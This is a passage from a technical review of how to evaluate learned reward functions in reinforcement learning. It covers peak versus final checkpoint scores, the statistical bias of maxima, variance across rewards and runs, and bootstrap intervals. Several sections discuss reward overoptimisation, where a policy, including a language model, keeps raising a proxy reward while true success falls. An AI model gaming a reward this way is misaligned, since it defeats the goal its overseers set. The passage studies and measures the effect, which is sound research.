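| Checkpoint chosen on separate validation episodes | $\frac{1}{R}\sum_i F_{i,c(i)}$ | 76.7% |
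| Area under the curve | $\frac{1}{RK}\sum_i \sum_j F_{ij}$ | 51.3% |

In the fifth row, $c(i)$ is the checkpoint of run $i$ that did best on validation episodes, which the evaluator uses only to choose checkpoints. The 76.7% figure assumes that the checkpoints chosen this way were 3, 5 and 2. The choice for run 2 was a mistake, which can happen when there are few validation episodes.

The last checkpoint is what a user gets by training for the planned budget and stopping. The mean of the last $k$ checkpoints describes a typical policy from late in training. Averaging each run's best checkpoint assumes that someone stops every run at its peak. The best point of the averaged curve can never be higher than that average, because it uses one stopping time for all runs. The area under the curve also rewards fast learning. Booth and colleagues used a similar measure when they counted their agents'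 successes over all of training.

### Eureka's rule

Ma and colleagues average each run's best checkpoint. For each final reward they train five policies with PPO, score ten checkpoints taken at fixed intervals, keep the highest score from each run and average the five:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\ \max_{1\le j\le 10} F_{ij}$$

A policy that solves the task at checkpoint 4 but can no longer solve it by checkpoint 10 still receives the full score. The human-written rewards and the other baselines are scored the same way, over the same number of checkpoints, so no reward has more chances at a high score than another.

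Before this final test, GPT-4 also receives the success metric's values at intermediate checkpoints, along with the values of each reward component, and uses them to revise the reward code. Selecting rewards by the same metric can also inflate scores. Eureka's results therefore describe what a reward can achieve when somebody can measure success throughout and use it to choose both the reward and the stopping point.

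Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused the rule in *RF-Agent*, which organises the search for language-model-written rewards as a tree. For each of 17 tasks, they took the winning reward's maximum checkpoint score from each of five training seeds and averaged the five scores. They ran Eureka and another search system, Revolve, with the same number of sampled rewards and scored all three systems this way, so the results are comparable. They also plotted success rates during training for some two-handed tasks, which lets readers see whether a policy keeps what it has learned.

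Comparing a peak score with a final score from another paper can mislead. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues documented a case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). CURL and SUNRISE, two algorithms for learning Atari games from little experience, appeared clearly better than an older algorithm, DER. But their scores came from protocols that involved a maximum, and DER's did not. When the team scored DER under the newer protocols, most of the apparent improvement disappeared.

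### Why a maximum is too high

Even if every checkpoint in a run is equally good, the highest measured score will overestimate their true performance, because it comes from the checkpoint with the luckiest evaluation.

Suppose $K$ checkpoints all have the true success rate $p$, and the evaluator scores each on $n$ episodes of its own. Each score then has the standard error $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the probability that all $K$ scores fall below $x$ is

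$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-p}{\sigma}\right)^{K}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the maximum, and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j F_j\right] = p + m_K\,\sigma, \qquad m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The multiplier $m_K$ is 0 for a single checkpoint, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. It grows slowly and never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln K}$. The number of episodes matters more, since a quarter as many episodes doubles the bias.

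If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each is evaluated on 100 episodes, the standard error of each estimate is 5 points. The expected peak is then about 59%, which is $1.87 \times 5 \approx 9$ points too high. With ten checkpoints and only ten episodes each, the standard error is 15.8 points and the expected peak is about 24 points too high. The table gives the bias for other numbers of checkpoints and episodes, also at a true rate of 50%.

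| Episodes per checkpoint | 5 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 points | 24 points | 29 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 8 points | 9 points |
| 500 | 3 points | 3 points | 4 points |

The mean of five runs' maxima is as biased as a single run's maximum, so adding runs only narrows the uncertainty interval around a number that is too high. Averaging the runs' curves before taking the maximum reduces the bias, from 9 points to about 4 with five runs.

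In practice, usually only some checkpoints are close to the best. This makes the bias smaller, but on average the measured peak is still at least as high as the true one. Using the same starting positions for every checkpoint also reduces the bias, because the scores then share some of their random error. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the 9-point bias falls to 6.6 points.

Using the same number of checkpoints for every reward does not remove the bias. With 20 checkpoints and 100 episodes per checkpoint, a reward whose policies have a true success rate of 95% gets a peak less than 4 points too high, since there is little room above 95%. For a reward whose policies succeed 50% of the time, the peak is 9 points too high. The measured gap between the two rewards is then about 39 points, while the true gap is 45.

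How much of this applies to Eureka depends on how many episodes each checkpoint score is based on. Its simulator runs on graphics processors and can run many episodes quickly, so sampling error may have added very little. The maximum would then mostly reflect real changes in the policy during training. It would still be higher for a reward whose policies' success rates swing between 40% and 80% than for one whose policies stay at 60%.

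Running the best checkpoint again on fresh episodes and reporting only the new score removes the sampling bias. In the example with 20 checkpoints, the new score would average 50%, the true success rate. This takes 100 episodes per run on top of the 2,000 already used to find the peak.

### How large the gap is in practice

In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report both peak and late scores for a simulated humanoid robot doing household tasks. They trained each method three times per task and scored about 20 checkpoints per run on 100 episodes each. None of the methods used a learned reward, but the choice of checkpoint raises the same problem for them. The peak column below averages each run's best checkpoint and the next column averages the last five, both over nine tasks. The final column leaves out the task of closing a dishwasher.

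| Method | How it learns | Peak | Last five | Gap | Gap without the dishwasher task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Imitating demonstrations | 74.0% | 67.9% | 6.1 points | 6.0 points |
| Diffusion Policy | Imitating demonstrations | 61.1% | 55.7% | 5.5 points | 5.0 points |
| CQN-AS | Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 59.0% | 50.3% | 8.7 points | 7.0 points |
| DEAS | Reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset | 54.4% | 40.8% | 13.6 points | 6.6 points |

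On the dishwasher task, DEAS peaked at 97.0% but averaged 27.2% over the last five checkpoints, while Diffusion Policy peaked at 60.3% and averaged 50.9%. Switching from the peak to the average therefore reverses their ranking.

A drop of 70 points is much too large to come from picking lucky evaluations. But every episode in this task starts from the same state, so a small change in the policy could turn nearly all 100 episodes from successes into failures at once. That may explain the wide swings in scores, and it means that 100 episodes here give much less evidence than 100 episodes from varied starting states would.

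The gaps of five to seven points on the other tasks are harder to interpret, because evaluation noise alone could produce them at middling success rates, as the calculation above shows. But Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 episode seeds for every checkpoint, which should reduce the noise, so part of the gap may be real decline. They also note that the ranking changes on a task where the robot moves a plate. ACT leads Diffusion Policy by 70.0% to 67.3% at the peak and trails by 60.1% to 61.7% at the end. The standard errors of the late scores are about 1 and 4 points, however, so it would be unwise to conclude anything from either ranking.

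Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the noise problem by evaluating far more thoroughly. They trained PPO with 30 seeds in each of seven simulated control environments, and estimated the return of each policy in the sequence from 500 fixed starting states. They could then check which policy each of three selection rules would have returned:

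- *Last* returns the final policy.
- *Train* returns the policy with the highest average over the 50 most recent training episodes.
- *Validation* returns the policy that did best on five separate episodes, with the checks spaced out so that they cost about 20% as much as the training.

They propose three measures, each between 0 and 1. Let $f_t$ be the return of the policy at update $t$, $f^*$ the best return so far, $\bar f$ the average so far, $f_{\min}$ the lowest so far and $\tilde f$ the return of the selected policy. Degradation measures how far the current policy has fallen from the best:

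$$\delta_t = \frac{f^* - f_t}{f^* - \min(f_t, \bar f)}$$

Selection accuracy measures how much of the available improvement the selected policy keeps:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\tilde f - f_{\min}}{f^* - f_{\min}}$$

For the validation rule, $f^*$ also includes policies that the run could have reached by using the validation steps for training, which counts those steps against the rule. The third measure, selection efficiency, is the fraction of the run completed when a policy at least as good as the selected one first appeared.

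For example, suppose a run of 100 updates has a lowest return of 0, an average of 60, a best of 100 and a last of 80, and a policy first reached 80 at update 40. The "last" rule has an accuracy of 0.8 and an efficiency of 0.4, and degradation is $20/40 = 0.5$.

Echevarrieta and colleagues divided each run into an early, a middle and a late phase, which gives 21 combinations of environment and phase. Median degradation was below 0.5 in 18 of them. It varied a good deal between environments, from 0.02 for landing a simulated spacecraft to 0.44 for a two-legged walker. This table counts the combinations in which the median accuracy or efficiency was at least 0.75:

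| Selection rule | High accuracy | High efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Train | 20 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Validation | 21 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

These medians suggest a smaller gap than the abstract does when it says that common selection practices "can deviate considerably" from the best policy. The last policy usually kept at least three quarters of the available improvement. Its low efficiency partly reflects runs that continued long after the policy stopped improving, which wastes computing time but doesn't worsen the result. However, an accuracy of 0.75 still counts as high, even though it would mean losing 25 percentage points on a task where success rose from 0% to 100%.

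The advantage of validation grew with degradation. Excluding ties, it returned a better policy than the last rule in 66% of comparisons when degradation was low, 95% when it was moderate and 100% when it was high. The researchers had chosen the validation settings for their accuracy on the same environments, which probably inflates its results slightly. The train rule improved much less on the last rule. Its scores come from episodes that were also used to update the policy, and averaging 50 recent episodes mixes scores from several policies.

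All of this concerns agents trained and validated on the environment's own reward. An agent trained on a learned reward can be scored on either that reward or the environment's, and the two scores can be highest at different checkpoints.

### The case for the final checkpoint

Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, argue for scoring the last checkpoint of a fixed training budget. This rule is set in advance and evaluates the policy that the training procedure produces, whereas averaging several late checkpoints requires choosing how many to include, how far apart they should be and how to weight them. They warn that the average can hide a decline or an oscillation near the end of training and can change how methods rank. Training with more seeds does not solve this, because it measures how much runs differ from each other, not how much a policy changes within one run.

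One paper on offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded data without trying anything out, tested its method on 50 simulated tasks with five training seeds each. The method scored 75.0 at the last checkpoint, after a million updates, and 73.1 when averaged over the checkpoints at 800,000, 900,000 and one million updates. It led its competitors by about 20 points either way, so the choice of scoring rule made no difference to the paper's main conclusion.

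Averaging made a large difference to one task, a maze for a simulated humanoid. The final policies succeeded 86.0% of the time, but the three-checkpoint average was 32.1%, so the two earlier checkpoints must have averaged about 5%. Results varied little between the five seeds, so the policies probably did improve late in training, and the average badly understated what the finished policies could do. An average over late checkpoints is a fair summary only if learning has already levelled off.

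Tarasov and Katzschmann also reran competing methods under their own protocol. One of them, DriftQL, scored 84.2 on a group of mazes in its original paper and 77.3 in the rerun, although both scores came from the final checkpoint. They could not identify the cause. Using the same checkpoint rule removes one source of disagreement between papers, but others can be just as large.

For comparing rewards, an average over late checkpoints seems a better default than the last checkpoint's score, provided that the window is fixed in advance and the curves have levelled off. A single checkpoint may happen to fall in a temporary dip, and its score has more sampling error. At 50% success, this error is 5 points for one checkpoint with 100 episodes, but about 2 points for five such checkpoints together. The average does not describe any particular policy, however, so anyone who intends to use the finished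 policy needs the last checkpoint's own score. Neither measure has the upward bias of a maximum, and reporting both requires no extra evaluation once the checkpoints have been scored.

### Who can make use of the peak

Peak performance is relevant to users who can measure success during training, because they can keep the best checkpoint even if the policy later collapses. Eureka's users can do this, since the system requires a success metric to run. For them, the most realistic score comes from choosing a checkpoint on validation episodes and testing it on new ones, because that score reflects the mistakes they would make in choosing.

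Most learned rewards are meant for tasks where success is hard to measure, but finding the peak requires the metric that the reward is supposed to replace. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, somebody would have had to watch videos from every checkpoint to find the best one. On a physical robot, testing 20 checkpoints ten times each takes 200 trials per run, or 1,000 for five runs. It might make more sense to use that many judged attempts to improve the reward.

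Evaluators also cannot rely on the learned reward to choose a checkpoint during overoptimisation, because it keeps rising while the success rate falls. The checkpoint with the highest learned reward then tends to be a late one with a low success rate. Separate validation episodes do not help if the evaluator scores them with the same flawed reward.

A practical compromise is to find a good stopping time in a few trial runs where success is measurable, for instance in a simulator, and use it everywhere else. This corresponds to the best point of the averaged curve. The chosen time will look better on the trial runs than it is, so the evaluator should test it on new runs. The stopping time may also transfer badly to settings where the policy learns faster or slower.

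If a reward is meant for use without a success metric, the main reported result should be the success rate at the end of a fixed training budget. The peak is still worth reporting because it helps diagnose failures. If policies trained on a reward reach 80% success but end at 30%, the reward contains enough information to teach the task, and stopping earlier or limiting how far the policy can change might prevent the decline. Neither will help if the policies never exceed 30%.

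### What a drop says about the reward

A fall from peak to final performance does not by itself show that the reward is at fault. Reinforcement learning can be unstable with a perfectly good reward, and the bias of the maximum creates an apparent drop where there is none. The control arm is subject to both effects. Subtracting its drop leaves an estimate of the part that comes from the learned reward:

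$$\text{excess drop} = (\text{peak} - \text{final})_{\text{learned}} - (\text{peak} - \text{final})_{\text{control}}$$

If the success rate falls from 80% to 50% with the learned reward and from 85% to 75% in the control arm, the excess drop is 20 points.

The subtraction is imperfect when the two arms succeed at different rates. Suppose the true success rate stays at 50% with the learned reward and 95% with the control. With 20 checkpoints and 100 episodes per checkpoint, the measured drops will average about 9 and 4 points, so the learned reward will seem to cause a decline of more than 5 points. Scoring each run's best checkpoint again on new episodes, in both arms, removes this error.

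Plotting the learned reward alongside the success rate helps to explain a drop in success. If the learned reward rises while success falls, the policy is overoptimising that reward. If both fall, the learning algorithm is the likelier cause, because the policy has got worse even by the standard it was trained on. The reward can still contribute, for example through occasional extreme values that destabilise training, but the fix would be different from the one for overoptimisation.

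A small excess drop is weak evidence that a reward is sound. The drop is also small if the policy never learned the task, and performance might have declined with longer training.

### A formula for overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how success rises and falls as a language model trains on a learned reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on preference labels from the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

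They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

relative to the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains from the proxy early on, and $\beta$ how quickly the gains turn into losses. Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxies suffered less overoptimisation.

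To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The second derivative is $-\beta/d$, which is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting $d^*$ into the curve gives the height of the peak:

$$R(d^*) = \beta\, d^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The curve returns to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is $e \approx 2.7$ times its value at the peak and further optimisation has undone all of the policy's gains.

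The formula also shows why peak and final scores can give such different impressions of two rewards. Take two invented proxies with $\alpha = 1$, one with $\beta = 0.40$ and the other with $\beta = 0.35$:

| | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Gold score at $d = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.40$ | 4.5 | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| $\beta = 0.35$ | 6.4 | 2.24 | 1.94 |

The second proxy's peak score is 25% higher than the first's, but its score is nearly two and a half times as high if training continues to $d = 10$. Comparing final scores exaggerates the difference between the proxies unless the user would train that far.

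Two policies with the same number of updates may have moved different distances from their starting points, so comparing their rewards at the same step can mean comparing different parts of their reward-versus-distance curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point affected the gold score much as stopping early did, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

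The curve is an empirical fit, and its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero, so it cannot be exact for very small changes. It may not suit a robot policy that starts from random weights, which must move far from its starting point to do anything useful. The gold standard was itself a model, and human judgements might not have followed the same curve.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, scored reward models by the amount of overoptimisation. Existing benchmarks, which test whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, had correlated only weakly with the quality of the policies trained on it. The team looked for benchmark designs whose results tracked overoptimisation more closely, and found that it helped to compare answers that differed in little besides correctness, to make many comparisons,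 and to collect the answers from a variety of language models.

However, benchmark designs that tracked overoptimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some measures of the trained policies' performance. Kim, Kang and colleagues therefore recommend using the degree of overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal. The mismatch may arise because a policy can avoid overoptimising a reward model by learning very little from it. A measure of decline needs to be reported alongside the performance the policy reached.

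## Combining results over independent runs

Two training runs on the same reward often end with different success rates, and the rates can differ even more between runs on two rewards learned by the same method. The evaluator has to combine the scores from all runs and estimate how much the result would change if the experiment were repeated.

### Three levels of randomness

Chance affects the scores at three levels: learning the reward, training a policy on it, and running the evaluation episodes.

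A learned reward depends on which clips people happened to compare, on the reward model's initial weights, or on the code a language model wrote in that run. Policies trained on the same finished reward also differ, because their networks start from different random weights and each agent meets different experiences as it learns. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) liken these two causes to nature and nurture in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. The evaluation episodes add sampling error.

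Policy training still varies between runs when the training seed is fixed. Agarwal and colleagues ran one algorithm twice on the same 100 seeds. The scores of runs that shared a seed were only weakly correlated, because GPU computation is not fully deterministic.

Error bars that reflect only variation across test items can be much too small. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model to reason in Greek in three runs that differed only in the training seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

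The training seed does not always make much difference. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, results from four seeds of the ACT policy differed no more than chance in the test episodes would explain. Seeds of the SmolVLA policy did differ, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. The study did not use a learned reward, but policy training and evaluation add noise in the same way with a learned reward.

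### One reward, or the method that produced it

The level to repeat depends on the question.

| Question | What to repeat | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| How good is this policy? | Evaluation episodes | The policy |
| How good is this reward function? | Policy training | The reward |
| How good is the method that produces such rewards? | Reward learning, then policy training on each new reward | The method |

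In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had a language model write rewards for teams of cooperating agents. After testing six candidates in the search, Urgun froze the best one and trained new policies on it in scenarios not used in the search. These teams won 89.9% of simulated battles, compared with 51.0% for the environment's default reward. Both rewards are fixed, so repeated policy training is the right evidence for comparing them.

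Urgun also compared GARDEN with two other search procedures, whose winning rewards led to win rates of 84.2% and 79.2%. More policy runs on the three winning rewards cannot show that GARDEN is the best procedure, because a second search with each procedure might change the ranking.

*WATERFALL* (2026) uses a single "generation seed" to control how a language model writes ten candidate rewards, and separate training seeds for the five or ten policies trained on each. The runs therefore evaluate only those ten rewards, not the range of rewards that the system might write. Cardenoso and Caarls, by contrast, repeated their whole search ten times.

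For a method that learns from human comparisons, researchers can repeat the reward learning with the same comparisons or with new ones. Refitting the reward model to the same comparisons shows how much the fitting varies. A claim about new judges or new clips also requires collecting new comparisons, which costs far more.

### The variance of the mean

Suppose a method produces $a$ rewards, each reward trains $b$ policies, and each policy attempts $n$ evaluation episodes. Let $\sigma_R$ be the standard deviation between rewards in true average success rate, and $\sigma_P$ the standard deviation between policies trained on the same reward. Let $\sigma_E^2$ be the variance of a single episode's result, which is $p(1-p)$ averaged over the policies. If the draws at each level are independent, the variance of the overall mean is

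$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar F) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{a} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{ab} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{abn}$$

Extra episodes shrink only the last term, and extra policy runs only the last two. Nothing but more rewards reduces the first.

Take ten rewards with five policy runs each, the design McKinney and colleagues used, and let $\sigma_R = 0.20$ and $\sigma_P = 0.10$. Leaving out the episodes for now, the standard error is

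$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{10} + \frac{0.01}{50}} = \sqrt{0.0042} \approx 0.065$$

An evaluator who treats the 50 runs as independent would divide their total variance by 50 and get

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 + 0.01}{50}} \approx 0.032$$

With five runs on each of ten learned rewards, treating all 50 runs as independent understates the uncertainty. The five runs on one reward share that reward's faults, so they give much less information about the method than five runs on five rewards. A 95% interval based on the ten reward averages extends about 15 points either side of the mean, compared with about 6 when all 50 runs are treated as independent.

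Evaluation noise hardly matters here. With 100 episodes per policy, the last term is at most $0.25/5000 = 0.00005$, which raises the standard error from 6.48 to 6.52 points.

The same 50 policy runs can give very different precision:

| Rewards | Policy runs per reward | Standard error for the method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 25 | 2 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 5 | 6.5 points |
| 5 | 10 | 9.1 points |
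| 1 | 50 | 20.0 points |

In the last row, the evaluator would know the quality of one reward to within a point or two but almost nothing about the method. They also could not detect this problem from the data, because a single reward gives no estimate of $\sigma_R$.

To compute the standard error of the overall mean, the evaluator averages the runs on each reward, then divides the standard deviation of the $a$ averages by $\sqrt{a}$. These averages already contain the noise from policy training and evaluation, so the evaluator does not have to estimate each variance separately. For one fixed reward, the standard error is the standard deviation of its $b$ policies' scores divided by $\sqrt{b}$.

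### How many policies to train on each reward

The best $b$ depends on the two variances and on costs. Let learning one reward cost $c_R$ and training and evaluating one policy cost $c_P$, so that the experiment costs $C = a(c_R + b\,c_P)$. With enough episodes to ignore the last term, substituting $a = C/(c_R + b\,c_P)$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar F) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{b}\right)(c_R + b\,c_P)$$

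Only two terms of the expanded product depend on $b$, namely $b\,\sigma_R^2 c_P$ and $\sigma_P^2 c_R / b$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma_R^2 c_P - \frac{\sigma_P^2 c_R}{b^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b^* = \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_R}\sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_P}}$$

The total budget drops out, so a larger budget should buy more rewards, with the same number of policies on each.

When a language model writes a reward in a single call, $c_R$ is close to zero and it is best to train one policy per reward. A search like Eureka's trains 80 policies before it produces a reward, which makes $c_R$ about 80 times $c_P$. With the standard deviations above, $b^* = 0.5\sqrt{80} \approx 4.5$. The exact choice matters little, because for the same budget one policy per reward would give a variance only 13% higher than four or five would.

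The ratio of the variances differs widely between tasks. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured it by training on every combination of five language-model-written rewards and five training seeds. They split the variance into a part due to the reward, a part due to the seed and a remainder. The table adds the seed part and the remainder together, since both make policies differ when the reward is fixed. Its last column gives $b^*$, calculated with $c_R = c_P$.

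| Task | Due to the reward | Due to policy training | Best $b$ at equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (find a key, open a door) | 96% | 4% | 1 |
| KeyCorridor (find a key along a corridor) | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Reacher (move a simulated arm to a target) | 19% | 81% | 2 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 7% | 93% | 4 |

These shares are rough, with a 95% interval for the reward's share of 66% to 100% on DoorKey and 0% to 63% on Hopper. But the DoorKey result fits another of their experiments. The standard deviation of success rates was 0.3 points across ten policies trained on the same DoorKey reward, but 47.5 points across policies trained on ten different rewards with the same seed. An evaluator who repeated only the policy training would have reported a tiny error bar, even though the result depended almost entirely on which reward the language model wrote.

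In most of their other experiments, Wang, Tang and colleagues trained one policy on each of ten rewards. They list this as a limitation because it mixes variance between rewards with variance between training runs. The design is still an efficient way to judge the method, and the spread of the ten scores gives a valid standard error. But a low score could come from either the reward or the training run, and training a second policy on a few of the failed rewards would help to separate the two.

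### Ways to summarise a set of runs

The mean is only one possible summary, and it can describe a policy that no run produced. In this invented example, each of two fixed rewards has trained 20 policies:

| | Success rates in order (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward A | 0, 0, 2, 4, 86, 88, 90, 90, 92, 92, 92, 92, 94, 94, 94, 94, 94, 96, 96, 98 |
| Reward B | 76, 78, 80, 80, 82, 82, 82, 84, 84, 84, 84, 84, 84, 86, 86, 86, 88, 88, 90, 92 |

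Policies trained with reward A either master the task or fail almost completely, and one in five fails. Policies trained with reward B do slightly worse than A's successful ones, but none of them fail.

| Measure | Definition | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of the scores divided by their number | 74.4% | 84.0% |
| Median | Middle score, or the average of the two middle ones | 92.0% | 84.0% |
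| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Mean after dropping the top and bottom quarters | 91.8% | 84.0% |
| Worst run | Lowest score | 0% | 76% |
| Best run | Highest score | 98% | 92% |
| Share above a threshold | Fraction of runs scoring over 50% | 80% | 100% |

The IQM drops A's five lowest runs, which are its four failures and one success, and its five highest. It excludes every failure unless failures make up more than a quarter of the runs. If eight of the 20 runs had failed, three failures would remain in the middle half and the IQM would drop to about 65%. If one of only five runs fails, dropping the lowest and highest runs removes that failure.

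Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM for combining scores across dozens of Atari games, where 1 is average human performance and some algorithms score above 50 on a single game. One such game can dominate a mean. The median avoids this but varies more from one set of runs to another, and it doesn't change even if scores on nearly half the games fall to zero. The IQM is a compromise between the two. Success rates are different because they never exceed 100%, so one extremely high score cannot distort their mean. The low scores that the IQM removes may also be the most important results.

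In the imitation benchmark, the reward-learning algorithm AIRL has a mean normalised score of 0.792 over ten runs on each of five tasks, but an IQM of 0.918. It did poorly on the two-legged robot and averaged only 0.63 on a simulated running robot. The IQM pools all 50 runs and drops the lowest quarter, so it can exclude most of the failures on these two tasks. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert without inferring a reward, has a mean of 0.932 and an IQM of 0.941. It leads AIRL by 0.14 on the mean but by only about 0.02 on the IQM.

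Patterson and colleagues advise caution about discarding any outliers. Scientists who study rats in mazes commonly exclude very poor performers because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge that would justify removing a failed run.

A score distribution avoids choosing a single threshold. It plots the share of runs that score above $\tau$, for every value of $\tau$. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs on each, where $x_{m,i}$ is the score of run $i$ on task $m$, the formula is

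$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,i} > \tau]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For Reward A, the curve drops to 80% almost at once, stays flat until 86% success and then falls steeply. The flat stretch means that no run scored in that range. The area under the curve equals the mean success rate across runs.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run on one reward beats a random run on another. To estimate it, compare every run on A with every run on B and count ties as half:

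$$\hat P(A > B) = \frac{1}{N_A N_B}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[x_i > y_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[x_i = y_j]\right)$$

Here A wins 306.5 of the 400 comparisons, or 77%, although its mean is almost ten points lower. The measure depends only on how often A wins, so a loss by 84 points counts the same as a loss by two. With several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues average the probability over them.

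*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model three times on each of two rewards and measured how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its written reasoning. The scores were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for a reward based on accuracy, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 for one based on faithfulness. By the formula above, the faithfulness reward has a 72% probability of improvement, but this estimate comes from only six runs. With one run of each, a researcher could have found the accuracy reward ahead by 0.047 or behind by 0.180.

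For a learned reward, a good report would give the mean, the share of runs above a threshold chosen in advance, and every run's score. Scores from twenty runs fit on one line, and readers can use them to calculate whichever summary suits their purpose.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a summary would vary if someone repeated the experiment. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed scores, using them in place of all the scores that could have occurred. It works for measures such as the IQM, which have no simple formula for the standard error.

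For one fixed reward and one task with $N$ runs, the steps are:

1. Draw $N$ scores at random from the observed ones, putting each back before the next draw. Some scores will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the summary, such as the mean, from this resample.
3. Repeat many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 resamples for measures that combine tasks.
4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

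With several tasks, the evaluator uses stratified resampling, drawing from each task's runs separately. Every resample then has the same number of runs per task as the real experiment, so hard tasks cannot be overrepresented by chance. The resulting interval applies only to new runs on the same tasks.

For a question about the method, the draws must also follow the structure of the experiment. If each task has its own $a$ learned rewards, a clustered bootstrap draws $a$ of them with replacement within each task and keeps all the policy runs of each drawn reward. Redrawing the runs within each reward as well would count part of the variation from policy training twice, because the rewards' averages already include it. If each reward model is used for all the tasks, its faults may appear in every one, so the bootstrap should draw whole reward models, each with its runs on all tasks.

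Luo and colleagues used a variant to compare fixed rewards, with five policies trained on each. They resampled the five runs separately for each reward but used the same resample of the 512 evaluation seeds for all rewards. Because every policy faced the same 512 starting situations, a resample with many hard situations lowers all the scores together, and much of that effect cancels in the difference between rewards.

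Bootstrap intervals are unreliable with three to five runs. With three, the chance that a resample consists of the lowest score three times is 1/27, or 3.7%. Because this is more than 2.5%, the 95% interval for the mean extends from the lowest score to the highest. All three scores fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time. If scores are distributed symmetrically, the true mean equals the median, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

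Two-peaked scores cause a worse problem, because a small set of runs can miss the lower peak entirely. A reward that fails in one run out of five on average has a 51% chance of showing no failures in three runs and a 33% chance in five. If three runs score 90%, 92% and 94%, bootstrapping them gives an interval from 90% to 94%, because resampling cannot produce a failure that was not in the data.

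Agarwal and colleagues drew small samples from 200 runs of an Atari algorithm to check how often confidence intervals contained the true value. Intervals for the average score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95% coverage, and for many games 30 were not enough. Stratified intervals for all 26 games together worked well with about ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. Evaluations with only one task can't benefit from this pooling. A clustered bootstrap is limited by the number of learned rewards because each reward is one cluster, so 20 policy runs on each of three rewards provide only three clusters.

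With so few runs or rewards, an interval based on Student's $t$ distribution is usually safer because it is wider. For three values, it extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with about 2 for a large sample. However, it assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, which two-peaked scores are not. Reporting the individual scores is better than relying on either interval alone.

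### The best of several runs

Some researchers report only the best of $N$ runs. This practice has a long history in evolutionary computation, which searches for good solutions by random variation. *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022) quotes Eiben and Jelasity's argument that average performance "is not that relevant" because, in practice, people often run an algorithm many times and keep the best solution.

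Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, reject this argument for reporting the best result. They accept that running an algorithm $N$ times and using the best result is "perfectly legitimate", but object that another researcher cannot reproduce that result. Agarwal and colleagues explain that making $N$ runs of algorithm $A$ and keeping the best is a different algorithm, $A^N$, and that the best of $N$ runs is a single result from it. Measuring $A^N$ properly means repeating the whole procedure, or estimating its average result from a larger set of runs.

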